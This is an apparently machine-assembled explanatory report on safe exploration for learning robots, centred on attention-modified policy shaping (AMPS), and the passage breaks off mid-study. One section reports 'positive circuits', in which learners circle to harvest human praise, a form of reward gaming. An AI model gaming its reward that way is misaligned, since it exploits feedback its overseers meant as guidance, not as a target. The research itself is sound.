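# Restricting a learning robot to approved actions while no supervisor is present

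## Why a robot that learns alone is a safety problem

A learning robot improves at a task by trying actions and recording how they turn out, and some of those actions go badly. In a laboratory, somebody is usually nearby to step in, but a robot that keeps learning for months in a home will spend long stretches alone. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, in *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration* (2018), give the example of a household robot learning to put away dishes. The robot already has a workable way of putting cups away but is still trying motions that might be more efficient. If it keeps trying them while the household is out, the likely result is "broken glass all over the kitchen". They propose that a robot left alone should use a way of handling cups that people already trust, even if it is slow, and experiment only when somebody is watching.

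### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error, guided by rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996), a survey of the field, sets out the standard model. At each step the robot receives the current state, which is its representation of the situation, and takes one of the actions available there. The action changes the state and produces a reward, which is a single number. The goal is to find a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that collects as much reward as possible over the long run. The robot sees only the reward and the new state that follow its action, and nobody tells it which action would have been best.

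Kessler Faulkner and colleagues simplified the kitchen to a cup on a table, which they divided into a grid of 6 by 8 squares. The state is the square the cup is in. Four of the actions push the cup one square north, south, east or west, and a fifth leaves it where it is and brings in a new cup. In their simulation, the robot receives a reward of +100 for getting the cup to the goal square, −125 for pushing it off the table, and −1 for every other move, to discourage delay.

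Most pushes in this task earn nothing in themselves and are worth making only for what they lead to. Q-learning, a method that Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, deals with this by storing a number for every action in every state. This number, the Q-value, is the robot's estimate of the total future reward from taking that action, with distant rewards counting for less than near ones. After each action the robot corrects the estimate:

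$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the state, $a$ the action, $r$ the reward and $s'$ the state that follows; the maximum is the highest Q-value among the actions available in $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the weight of future reward, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far one experience moves the estimate. In the cup task $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. Suppose that pushing the cup east from some square has a Q-value of 20. The robot makes the push and receives a reward of −1, and the cup ends up in a square where the best action has a Q-value of 50. The value calculated from this experience is −1 + 0.9 × 50 = 44, which is 24 above the old estimate. The Q-value rises by a tenth of that gap, to 22.4.

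### Why the robot has to explore

A learning robot needs to explore by trying actions whose results are still uncertain. Kaelbling and colleagues explain what goes wrong if it always takes the action with the highest Q-value. Bad luck on an early try may lower the best action's estimate below that of a mediocre one. The robot then takes the mediocre action every time and never gathers the evidence that would correct the mistake. The mathematical guarantee for Q-learning requires even more exploration. The Q-values converge to the correct ones if the learning rate shrinks in a suitable way and the robot keeps trying every action in every state, without end.

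One common way to explore, and the one in the 2018 work, is Boltzmann exploration. The robot picks each action with a probability that rises with its Q-value:

$$\Pr(a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\tau}}$$

The constant $\tau$ is the temperature. *MaxInfoRL* (2024), a paper on exploration methods, explains that a temperature near zero makes the robot take the highest-valued action every time, while a very high one makes it choose uniformly at random. In between, the robot mostly takes the highest-valued action but sometimes takes another. With two actions whose Q-values are 2 and 1, and a temperature of 0.5, it takes the lower-valued one about 12% of the time. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues start at 0.5 and lower the temperature by 1% with each episode (one attempt at the task from start to finish). After a hundred episodes, with the same two Q-values, the robot would take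 the lower-valued action about 0.4% of the time.

This formula uses only Q-values and temperature. Two actions with equal Q-values get the same probability, even if the robot has tried one of them once and the other five hundred times. The probabilities are also the same whether or not anyone is in the room. García and Fernández (2015) write in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* that most exploration methods are "blind to the risk of actions".

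A robot's Q-values reflect a danger only after the damage is done. Suppose a cup-pushing robot starts with all its Q-values at zero, and a fall ends the attempt. The first time it pushes a cup over the edge from a given square, the Q-value of that push drops to −12.5. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds against it making the same push from that square again are then billions to one. But a robot that keeps its Q-values in a lookup table learns about each push separately, and if all four sides of the tabletop are open, 28 different pushes send a cup to the floor. Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023), in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors*, make the general point that a robot without a model of its surroundings cannot avoid a destructive action unless it has already tried that action or a similar one.

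A robot can fall 28 times in simulation without damage, but falls can break real equipment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a tutorial, gives the example of a drone, which cannot crash thousands of times to learn to fly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a survey of open research questions, notes that a cleverer method, which explores by following a coherent plan over a long period, could do more harm than one that makes random moves if the plan is bad.

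### What leaves with the supervisor

In this report, a supervisor is a person who watches the robot, can judge its actions and can stop it. The robot is attended while such a person is watching it and unattended otherwise, even if that person is somewhere in the house. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues define attention as watching the robot and staying aware of what it does.

The laboratory study records judging more fully than the supervisor's other tasks. After each push, participants could press a "Good" button, a "Bad" button, or neither. In the kitchen example, the supervisor sees the cup heading for the edge and stops the arm. A person would need some warning to do this, such as the laboratory robot gave by announcing the direction of each push beforehand. The researchers also often had to fix problems. When the cup caught on the table or fell off it, they put it where the robot expected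 it to be, and learning continued.

When a robot learns alone, nobody is there to prevent a bad action, and the consequences are worse because nobody is there to repair them. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) points out that the standard guarantees for exploration assume an ergodic environment, one in which the learner can get from any state to any other, so that no mistake is permanent. Most physical systems are not ergodic. A crashed helicopter, for example, cannot fly back to where it started. A tabletop with a researcher beside it is close to ergodic, because if the robot pushes a cup onto the floor, the researcher can put it back within seconds. Without the researcher, the cup stays on the floor until somebody comes home.

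Once the supervisor leaves, nobody stops the robot, repairs anything, or gives it new judgements. The only supervision it still has is the earlier judgements, which it can store along with the state and action each one was about.

More human supervision would help only up to a point. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* notes that a robot may need to explore too often for human checks of risky actions to be practical, or too fast for people to judge what they see. Gu and colleagues call the amount of human labour that complex real-world tasks would require "prohibitive". Any robot that learns over months will do some of its work unattended.

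### Harm, predictability and the final policy

People who call a learning method "safer" may mean any of three different things. They may mean that the robot avoids harm, breaking few cups and injuring no one, even while it learns. They may mean that it is predictable, so that someone who has watched it can tell what it will do after they leave. Or they may mean that it ends up with a good policy, one that does the task well once learning is over.

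A robot can easily be predictable without being safe or useful, and it can cause harm while learning to do its job well. A robot that drops every cup at the same corner of the table is predictable but harmful. One that never moves is predictable and breaks nothing, but it doesn't move the dishes either. A robot that explored recklessly all last month may now have an excellent policy, but it may have broken every cup in the house while learning it. Kaelbling and colleagues note that a learner that reaches the best policy as fast as possible may incur large penalties on the way, and that a slower one may collect more reward overall.

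Total reward, the usual measure, doesn't clearly separate harmful behavior from inefficient behavior. In the cup task, one fall lowers the total as much as 125 wasted moves, so a poor total may come from a robot that breaks things or from one that wanders about harmlessly. García and Fernández also define safe reinforcement learning broadly, as any learning of policies where reasonable performance or respect for safety constraints matters, during learning or afterwards.

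Safe exploration is a narrower idea. It means trying uncertain actions in order to learn while keeping the chance of serious or irreversible harm low. Moldovan and Abbeel define it exactly for a robot that may be recalled to a home state at an unknown moment. For a chosen probability $\delta$, an exploration policy is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy that would, with probability at least $\delta$, bring the robot home from wherever it is when recalled. For their helicopter, this means that it can still land safely with that probability whenever the experimenter decides to end the session. The definition covers only harm, so a robot could satisfy it while behaving quite erratically. Moldovan and Abbeel describe their own method as guaranteed safe but "potentially suboptimal".

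### The restriction and its relatives

Under the approved-action restriction, an unattended robot chooses only among the approved actions in its current state. An action is approved if people have given it more positive than negative judgements in that state. If no action is approved, the robot uses another rule, called the fallback.

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues built this into an algorithm called attention-modified policy shaping (AMPS). It falls back on policy shaping, an older method that treats human feedback as evidence about which action is right.

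A robot explores to find better ways of doing a task, and this restriction limits what it can find. If it has an approved way of moving a cup, it will not discover a better unapproved one while it is alone, however many hours it works. It can still learn which of its approved actions works best, but it has to wait for a supervisor before trying anything else. The restriction adds safety with little loss of performance when the approved way is nearly as good as the best one, but if somebody approved a poor way early on, the robot may repeat it for a long time.

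Researchers had been restricting exploration for years before 2018. García and Fernández divided the field into methods that change what the learner maximises, for instance by penalising variable results, and methods that keep the objective but change how the learner explores. The second group includes a branch for teacher advice, where they listed earlier work by Thomaz, one of the three people who developed AMPS. Restricting a robot to approved actions belongs in that branch, but is unusual in that the advice must still apply after the teacher has left.

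Another line of work uses mathematics instead of relying on people, as AMPS does. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) introduced a method for a rover to explore an unknown map outward from places known to be safe. A later paper that builds on it, *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (September 2026), proves that a robot can expand such a region without ever entering an unsafe state, with a probability the designer sets in advance. The robot adds a state only if a nearby state is safe by a wide enough margin, given a known limit on how quickly safety can change with distance. The proof holds only if that limit is correct and the robot starts in a safe place.

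Other recent methods assume that the permitted region is already defined. In *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026), the robot learns from behaviour that has only a small probability of leaving a predefined set of safe states. *Guardian* (2025) is the closest formal match to the approved-action restriction. It uses an external test to mark each action in each state as permissible or not, and the robot may use only policies that choose permissible actions. Human approval can serve as that test, but it is a looser one. The set of approved actions starts empty and grows only where people have watched, and the restriction does not apply wherever the set is still empty.

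In 2012, Moldovan and Abbeel described a problem that applies to any list of permitted actions. In their small example, the same first action begins both a safe plan and one that is certain to end in a state the robot cannot leave. Whether the action is safe depends on what the robot does next and how often, so they concluded that safety is a property of whole policies. A person who presses "Good" after a single push is judging only one action.

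## How human approval enters the robot's choice of action

A robot that already learns from reward can treat a person's judgements as part of that reward. Each "Good" adds to the reward for the last action, each "Bad" subtracts from it, and the Q-learning algorithm stays the same. Many early systems that learned from people worked this way. But such a robot tries to collect as much praise as it can, and people do not give praise expecting the robot to maximize it.

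### When praise counts as reward

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, illustrate the problem with a dog that should walk to the house along a path and keep out of the garden. Its owner praises steps along the path towards the door and scolds steps into the flower beds. The dog learns the route if it treats this feedback as a comment on what it has just done. But if it wants only the largest total of praise, it does better to turn back at the door, cross the garden despite the scolding, and walk up the path again.

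This works only if each round brings more praise than scolding, so the researchers tested whether people give feedback that way. They showed 39 participants imaginary dogs, each taking one step, and asked for a response on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). For 36 of the 39, the responses around one six-step loop added up to a net reward, and the average across all participants was +1.20 per round. Most participants also thought that dogs consider the future, with 92% saying that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all. In a second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight game days. They praised correct steps less as the dog improved, but 24 of them still gave the loop a net reward on the last day.

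Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call such loops positive circuits. They show that with a discount factor of 0.99, a loop that earns an average of 0.5 per step is worth about 50, which may be more than the learner can get by finishing the task. They took feedback from 19 people who had trained a simulated car to climb out of a valley, and had a program maximise the praise those people would have given. When future praise counted as much as present praise, the car did not reach the top with any of the 19 sets of feedback. The program did much better when it maximised only the immediate praise for each action. In a separate maze experiment, the learner also did well if reaching the goal sent it straight back to the start with its running total intact, so that finishing no longer ended the praise.

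Making praise worth fewer points might avoid the problem, but the designer can't work out how many from the word "Good" alone. Suppose a person watching the cup task approves of every push around some loop. If a "Good" is worth 20 points, circling forever is worth (20 − 1) / (1 − 0.9) = 190 points, so the robot will prefer it to a final push that earns 100 for reaching the goal and 20 for praise. If a "Good" is worth 1 point, it only cancels the 1-point penalty for the move.

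### How people teach

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) describes how people behave when they control a learner's reward. Eighteen participants taught Sophie, a simulated robot in a video-game kitchen, to bake a cake. They could send Sophie only positive or negative messages, not instructions. They could send a message with the mouse at any moment and attach it to an object by clicking on it. Sophie learned by ordinary Q-learning, with these messages as rewards.

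Almost 70% of the messages were positive. Most participants already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly, which counts against the researchers' first suspicion that Sophie earned more praise by improving. Some participants said in interviews that they thought Sophie would learn better from positive feedback. They may have been encouraging a pupil as well as judging its actions, or may have given up on negative messages because Sophie did not visibly react to them. When Thomaz and Breazeal added a separate button for encouragement in a later version of the game, people used the feedback channel less to encourage Sophie.

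Fifteen of the 18 participants also sent feedback about an empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf. Rewarding an empty bowl makes no sense as a judgment of anything Sophie had done, so they probably meant "use this next". A learning program credits such a message to the previous action, even if that action was a mistake.

Sophie's teachers gave more feedback as training went on, apparently because they noticed that it worked, whereas the dog trainers gave less praise for steps the dog had already mastered. The number of times a person has praised an action therefore depends partly on when the robot took it.

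For a robot that will later rely on approved actions, the bias towards praise may matter more than the loops, because a single "Good" is enough to approve an action that nobody has criticised. Of the 46 people Knox and Stone studied, who had trained programs to play Tetris or drive the simulated car, 45 gave more praise than criticism, including eight Tetris trainers whose programs could not clear even ten lines in a game. In Ho and colleagues' first experiment, 17 of the 39 dog trainers tended to reward any step that stayed on the path, even one leading away from the house. They seem to have used praise to mean that a step was allowed, whether or not it was useful. Such praise is reassuring if the aim is to avoid harm, but it is poor evidence that the action is the best one available.

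### Taking feedback as advice about actions

If "Good" is a comment on an action, a robot could choose whatever action people would praise. TAMER, which Knox and Stone (2009) introduced in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, works this way. The program learns to predict how its trainer would judge each action and takes the one with the best prediction, whether or not the trainer is still there. It does not add up future praise, so circling to collect more of it has no special value. Nine people trained it to play Tetris, and by the third game it was clearing about 66 lines on average. This was a much faster start than any earlier program had made, although some of those eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines. TAMER uses no reward from the task itself, so the trainer's judgement is its only standard. Policy shaping learns from both the task's reward and the trainer's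 judgement, so a robot that uses it can find better actions than the ones its trainer praised.

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues assume in *Policy Shaping* (2013) that a person knows which actions are right but that the robot sometimes receives the wrong feedback. Each judgement it receives is correct with probability $C$, so the feedback is perfect at $C = 1$ and no better than a coin toss at $C = 0.5$.

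Suppose that an action has received $p$ "Goods" and $n$ "Bads" in some state. If the action is right, the probability of that record is proportional to $C^p(1-C)^n$. If it is wrong, the probability is proportional to $(1-C)^p C^n$. Before any feedback, the method gives the two possibilities equal odds. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the probability that the action is right. The judgements on opposite sides cancel, leaving only the feedback balance $d = p - n$:

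$$\Pr(\text{right}) = \frac{C^{d}}{C^{d} + (1-C)^{d}}$$

With $C = 0.9$, an action that nobody has judged has a probability of 0.5. One "Good" raises it to 0.9, two raise it to about 0.99, and one "Bad" lowers it to 0.1. Eleven "Goods" and ten "Bads" have the same effect as one "Good", although a person would probably consider the first action disputed and the second little tested.

The robot also has its Q-values, which the Boltzmann formula turns into a probability for each action. Policy shaping multiplies this by the probability from the feedback and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

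$$\Pr(a) = \frac{\Pr_Q(a)\,\Pr_{\text{right}}(a)}{\sum_{b} \Pr_Q(b)\,\Pr_{\text{right}}(b)}$$

Multiplying is the correct way to combine two sources of evidence if they are independent. The example below has four possible pushes with equal Q-values. A person has approved of pushing east and disapproved of pushing west, and $C$ is 0.9.

| Push | Feedback balance | Probability from Q-values | Probability of being right | Product | Final probability |
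|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | +1 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.45 |
| North | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| South | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| West | −1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.05 |

The robot favours the approved push east but still chooses other actions 55% of the time. With the other balances unchanged, more approval can raise the share of pushes east to at most 48%, because an action's probability of being right cannot exceed 1, which is only twice the 0.5 given to a push that nobody has judged. Disapproval can bring this probability arbitrarily close to 0, and three "Bads" with no "Good" reduce it to about 0.001.

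Differences between Q-values can also outweigh approval. At a temperature of 0.5, an unjudged push whose Q-value is 0.35 higher than that of an approved push is the more likely choice, no matter how much praise the approved one has received. In a task where rewards run to 100, gaps of that size appear early. Approval therefore guides the robot mainly at the start, when it has little experience. That is sensible if feedback is meant to speed up learning, but it is a weak safeguard for a robot alone in a kitchen, because the robot will often try a push that nobody has seen it make.

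In their experiments, Griffith and colleagues used a stricter formula that they derived for tasks where each state has only one right action. It treats praise for one action as evidence against all the others. The same four pushes would get probabilities of 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01, and further praise for pushing east would bring its probability close to 1 as long as the Q-values stayed equal. But if pushing north were just as good, praise for pushing east would needlessly steer the robot away from pushing north.

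### Tests with a simulated teacher

Griffith and colleagues tested the method, which they named Advise, on small versions of two video games. In Pac-Man, the learner had to eat two food pellets on a 5-by-5 grid while avoiding a ghost. In Frogger, it had to cross a 4-by-4 grid with two moving cars and two water hazards. The learner gained 500 points for winning and lost 500 for losing. Feedback came from an oracle, a program that stood in for the human teacher and used a list a person had written beforehand of the right action in every state. This let the researchers vary how often the learner received feedback and how often that feedback was correct. Because Advise assumes that each state has a single right action, they took 10 points off all but one where several were equally good.

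They compared Advise with ordinary reward shaping, which adds feedback to the reward, and with two methods that use feedback to influence the choice of action directly. Those two action-selection methods had performed best of the eight that Knox and Stone (2010) tried in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*. All four methods were added to the same variant of Q-learning and run for 300 episodes. They scored the total reward on a scale where 0 is the result without feedback and 1 is the maximum possible.

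With perfect feedback after every action, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while the best of the other methods scored 0.58 and 0.16. With feedback after half the actions, 80% of it correct, Advise led in Frogger by 0.22 to 0.09, but in Pac-Man it scored 0.13 and another method, action biasing, scored 0.25. When feedback was either rare or barely better than chance, Advise scored near or above zero, whereas one of the other methods fell as low as −2.87 in Pac-Man. This steadiness is probably the best argument for policy shaping, since a designer seldom knows in advance how good the feedback will be.

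Reward shaping also produced the loops that the theory predicts. In Frogger, the learner could circle for ever if each judgement was worth more than one point, so the researchers had to keep the value at one. In Pac-Man, it moved back and forth between two squares until the ghost came close.

The rival methods had settings that depended on the size of the task. When the researchers enlarged Frogger to 33,360 states without changing those settings, the other three methods did about as well as a learner with no feedback, while Advise still did better. The only setting in Advise is the assumed value of $C$, which need not be exact. When feedback was 80% correct, assuming 55% lost nearly all of its benefit. Assuming 100% sped up learning in these games, but the researchers warn that overestimating $C$ can lead to a poor final policy, especially when feedback is rare. If the assumed value is exactly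 100%, a single mistaken "Bad" stops the robot from ever taking that action again, so its teacher can't correct the mistake.

### Tests with human teachers

An oracle that knows the right action in every state is an idealized substitute for a person. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tested the method with 26 volunteers. Each played Pac-Man for a few minutes, then watched videos of games in which Pac-Man paused after every move so that they could press one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. Because everyone judged the same moves, any difference in the results had to come from the feedback. For each volunteer, a learner then played 1,000 games using that person's judgements as a fixed set of advice.

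The researchers used the formula that allows several right actions in a state, with $C$ set to 0.7. For comparison, they built an oracle from a policy that always won. The oracle approved of a move if that policy would have made it and disapproved otherwise. They expected the oracle to be the better teacher, but learners did better with human feedback. The table gives the average score over the 1,000 games on two boards.

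| Source of feedback | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Oracle | 444 | 372 |
| People, with no instruction about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means no mistake | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means Pac-Man could have done better | 459 | 410 |

The oracle judged moves against a single winning strategy and criticised every departure from it, including moves that belonged to other winning strategies. People accepted several good strategies, so their feedback left the learner free to use any of them. The learner found an optimal policy on these boards in every case, so the advantage was faster improvement.

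These results show that untrained people can give useful feedback, at least on a game they have just played. They are less informative about supervising a live robot, because the participants judged recordings made by the researchers and did not have to follow a learner whose behaviour changed from one game to the next. The formula also treats repeated judgements as independent, but Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that someone who misjudges a move once may well misjudge it again. If so, five "Goods" from one person are weaker evidence than the formula assumes.

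### What silence means

The volunteers pressed neither key after about 30% of the moves. Ordinary policy shaping ignores these moves, but silence might also carry information. Someone who gives no feedback on a sensible move may be content with it, or may have noticed that it could have been slightly better.

To test whether instructions about silence change people's feedback, Cederborg and colleagues first had everyone judge two videos without any such instruction. They then gave each half of the group one of the two instructions in the table and had everyone judge the same games again, mirrored so that the videos looked new. Telling people that silence would count as "no mistake" made their feedback noticeably less useful, lowering it to about the level of the oracle's. Telling them that silence would count as criticism made little difference.

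The researchers also tried having the learner count silence as "Good" or as "Bad". Counting it as "Good" improved learning, and was still the better choice when the teachers had been told that the learner would take silence as criticism. People may tend to stay silent when they are satisfied, but the experiment cannot establish that, because the recorded games were better than random play and anything that steered the learner towards their moves would have helped. Marking every recorded move "Good", without any human judgement, worked significantly better than marking every one "Bad".

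A household robot should also be cautious about silence, since the person may have looked away. TAMER does not learn from silent moments because, as Knox and Stone point out, the trainer may not be paying attention or may have stopped training. Under the approved-action restriction, silence alone never counts as approval, so some acceptable actions will stay unapproved because nobody pressed the button. But if silence did count, a robot that could not tell whether anyone was watching would treat everything it did in an empty house as approved.

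## Exploring when watched and using approved actions when alone

Ordinary policy shaping combines feedback with Q-values in the same way whether or not anyone is watching. AMPS, a 2018 algorithm by Kessler Faulkner and colleagues, keeps the policy-shaping formula but changes which actions go into it. The robot tries more actions its teacher has not yet seen when the teacher is watching, and keeps to actions people have approved when it is alone.

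### The algorithm step by step

For each state, the robot keeps one list of the actions the teacher has seen it take there and another of the approved actions. If the teacher watches an action and presses "Bad" or no button, the action goes only on the list of seen actions. Approval in one state doesn't carry over to another, so the robot may have approval to push east from the middle of the table but not from the next square along.

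Before each action, the robot checks whether it has the teacher's attention. If it does, then half the time, at random, it considers only actions that the teacher has not yet seen in this state, which bring new information. The other half of the time, it considers only approved actions, which are likely to lead to better parts of the table, where further feedback is more useful. If nobody is watching, the robot considers only approved actions.

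The robot then applies the policy-shaping formula to the actions it is considering and gives all others a probability of zero. If the teacher has already seen every action in this state or has approved none of them, the robot may have no actions to consider. In that case, it uses ordinary policy shaping to choose among all its actions.

The 2018 pseudocode has a small error here. Read literally, it sends the robot to the fallback when the teacher has seen none of the available actions, which is when the robot has the most to show. *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping* (Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez et al., 2019) restates the algorithm more clearly, defining a separate set of unseen actions and having the robot fall back only if the set it picked is empty.

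The robot updates its Q-values after every action, whether or not a supervisor is present, but it can add to its list of approved actions only while someone is watching. If it just repeated familiar actions while supervised, it would have few to choose from when alone.

### The four pushes again

The table below applies AMPS to the earlier example of four pushes with equal Q-values, one approved and one criticised. It assumes that nobody has yet seen the robot push north or south from this square.

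| Push | Feedback balance | Ordinary policy shaping | AMPS, attended | AMPS, unattended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | +1 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1 |
| North | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| South | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| West | −1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

While the teacher is watching, AMPS behaves here much like ordinary policy shaping. When the teacher leaves, the chance of an unapproved push drops from 55% to zero and stays there whatever the Q-values are. An unattended AMPS robot will push east even if its Q-value for pushing north is 50 points higher.

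Q-values matter again when more than one action is approved. Suppose the teacher has also pressed "Good" once for pushing north, and pushing north has a Q-value 1 higher than pushing east. At a temperature of 0.5, the unattended robot then pushes north 88% of the time and east 12%.

The attended probabilities also change as the teacher sees more. If the teacher watches the pushes north and south and stays silent about both, no unseen actions remain, and half of the robot's attended choices in this square use ordinary policy shaping. Its chance of pushing east rises to 72.5%. North and south get 12.5% each, and the criticised push west rises from zero to 2.5%.

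If the only feedback in a square is one "Bad" for pushing west, an unattended robot has to use the fallback. It still pushes west about 6% of the time and makes each of the other pushes about 31% of the time. In a square with no feedback, it explores exactly as a robot without a teacher would, even at the edge of the table. Protecting the cup therefore depends on an unbroken chain of approvals. If every square on the route has an approved push, and each approved push leads to another such square, the robot never leaves the route. A gap can send it into unfamiliar squares, where it keeps exploring until it happens to reach a square with an approved push.

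### The comparison with infants

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues compare this behaviour to social referencing, in which infants explore new actions while looking to a trusted adult for feedback. Walle, Reschke and Knothe (2017) describe a standard demonstration in *Social Referencing*. An infant crawls over a sheet of clear plastic with an apparent four-foot drop beneath it, while a parent on the far side looks frightened or pleased. Infants reliably look at the parent when they reach the drop, then cross or hold back depending on the parent's expression.

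The comparison is loose, because the infant checks before moving, whereas the robot moves and then waits for a verdict. For a dangerous action, a verdict that comes afterwards is too late to prevent the first accident. Walle and colleagues also require the learner to seek out the information actively, and they distinguish social referencing from operant conditioning, in which a learner comes to associate signals or actions with good or bad outcomes. A robot that pushes a cup, receives a "Bad" and never asks for attention looks more like a case of conditioning. (The 2019 version of AMPS does ask for attention.)

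However, the 2018 paper cites a 1982 article by Feinman, whose definition is much wider. According to Bretherton's *Social referencing, intentional communication, and the interfacing of minds in infancy*, Feinman counts any situation in which infants rely on another person's appraisal to form their own, including appraisals they did not ask for. AMPS fits that definition better.

Infants can also use an adult's reaction some time after seeing it, as an unattended robot must. *Emotional Movement Kinematics Guide Twelve‐Month‐Olds’ Visual, but Not Manual, Exploration* (2025) describes an experiment by Mumme and Fernald in which infants watched videos of actors reacting to objects and could then play with the same objects. Twelve-month-olds avoided an object that had drawn a negative reaction, but ten-month-olds did not. AMPS is stricter, because the older infants could still play with everything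 else, while AMPS rules out anything that nobody has praised.

Psychologists have not settled why infants look at adults in these situations. *Determining the Function of Social Referencing* (Ehli, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) reviewed evidence that infants are seeking information or comfort, and found mixed results on how looking affects exploration. The comparison with infants may make AMPS easier to picture, but evidence for the algorithm has to come from its own experiments.

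### The simulated table

In the simulation, the cup always started in the same square, five pushes from the goal. The goal was on the edge of the 6-by-8 table, where one push in the wrong direction would drop the cup. The researchers put the goal there because a robot learning from reward alone tends to avoid the edges, where falls happen, and a teacher can guide it to them. The robot received 100 points when the cup reached the goal square and lost them if it pushed the cup off that square, so it could not collect them twice. It lost 125 points for a fall and 1 point for every other move.

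An oracle gave feedback in place of the teacher, approving of any push towards the goal and disapproving of any push away from it. When attentive, it gave feedback 90% of the time, to imitate a person who sometimes misses a move. When inattentive, it gave none. Its feedback was always correct, although the robot used $C = 0.9$, which allows for errors.

The researchers compared AMPS with ordinary policy shaping over 100 episodes and repeated the comparison 100 times. They measured the area under the learning curve, which is the total reward over all the episodes. A robot that always took the shortest route would score roughly 9,500. The table gives the average area for three amounts of attention, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

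| Episodes with attention | Policy shaping | AMPS | Gain from AMPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 4,878 (1,357) | 7,024 (549) | 44% |
| Half | 5,441 (775) | 6,854 (679) | 26% |
| All | 6,446 (547) | 6,832 (405) | 6% |

All three differences are statistically significant. In the first condition, the oracle watched two sessions of ten episodes each. The two algorithms did about equally well during the first session, but AMPS performed much better in the unattended period that followed.

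The gain shrinks with more attention because ordinary policy shaping improves while AMPS stays at nearly the same level. AMPS with 20 attended episodes scored 9% higher than ordinary policy shaping with 100. The main benefit of AMPS in this task was that it learned well from little feedback, which is useful for a household robot whose owner only watches occasionally.

Part of the 6% gain under constant attention may reflect the settings. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary policy shaping might have matched AMPS there if it had explored more aggressively. But they chose the learning rate and discount factor to suit ordinary policy shaping, so not every setting favored AMPS.

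AMPS scored slightly lower (by under 3%) with constant attention than with 20 attended episodes. The researchers do not discuss the drop, but the way the algorithm chooses actions may explain it. A watched robot uses about half its choices to try unseen actions, or for ordinary policy shaping when none are left, whereas an unattended robot heads straight for the goal if it has approved actions along the way. Once the robot knows a good route, further attention therefore mostly gives it more chances to leave that route.

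The arithmetic of Q-learning probably explains why ordinary policy shaping does so badly after the teacher leaves, even though it has received the same kind of feedback. The researchers did not test this explanation. Suppose that all Q-values start at zero. Each time the robot makes an approved push far from the goal, it loses 1 point and gains nothing yet, so the Q-value of that push falls a little. After four tries it is about −0.34. At a temperature of 0.5, that makes an untried push in the same square more likely than an approved push that has received a single "Good". The reward at the goal would eventually correct this, but it spreads back by only one square per successful trip, so the robot has to complete the five-push route at least five times before the reward reaches the opening push. Until then, ordinary policy shaping lets the robot stray from the approved route. An unattended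 AMPS robot keeps making the approved pushes, and each trip brings it closer to Q-values that favour them too.

In this simulation, the oracle was a nearly ideal teacher. On an open grid, every push towards the goal is part of some shortest route, so the oracle approved only the best available pushes, and it never approved a push off the table. Restricting the robot to approved actions therefore could not force it to take a poor or dangerous route. The simulation does not show how much worse AMPS would perform if people had approved second-best actions.

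Gaps in the approvals were also unlikely to last. The oracle had a 59% chance of commenting on all five pushes of a single watched trip, and ten episodes gave it several opportunities to fill in what it had missed. A gap may have remained at the goal, because no push from that square leads towards the goal, and the researchers do not explain how the oracle judged the fifth action, which leaves the cup in place and brings in a new one. If the oracle never approved of that action, the robot had to use its fallback on the goal square, which is one push from the edge.

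The 2019 work also compared methods on another task, in which a simulated robot sorted four cups by colour into two boxes. With a supervisor attending to about one action in three, a version of AMPS scored an average area of 8,000 over 100 episodes, ordinary policy shaping scored 6,987, and Q-learning without feedback scored 5,738. The advantage of about 14% over ordinary policy shaping shows that AMPS can help with more than one task. The comparison could not measure whether AMPS reduces harm, because nothing in the simulation could break and the worst mistake, declaring the cups sorted when they were not, brought only a 10-point penalty.

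### Ten people and a real cup

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues then tried both algorithms on Poli, a robot with a jointed arm and a two-fingered gripper. Poli put its closed gripper inside a cup and moved the cup a fixed distance across a real table. The researchers expected AMPS to earn more reward than ordinary policy shaping, both in total and while the supervisor wasn't paying attention.

Fourteen people from the campus took part, and the researchers excluded four because of errors by the robot or by people. Each participant watched only one of the two algorithms. They gave feedback for ten episodes, ignored the robot for five, gave feedback for four more, and left it alone for one. Each episode lasted at most twenty pushes.

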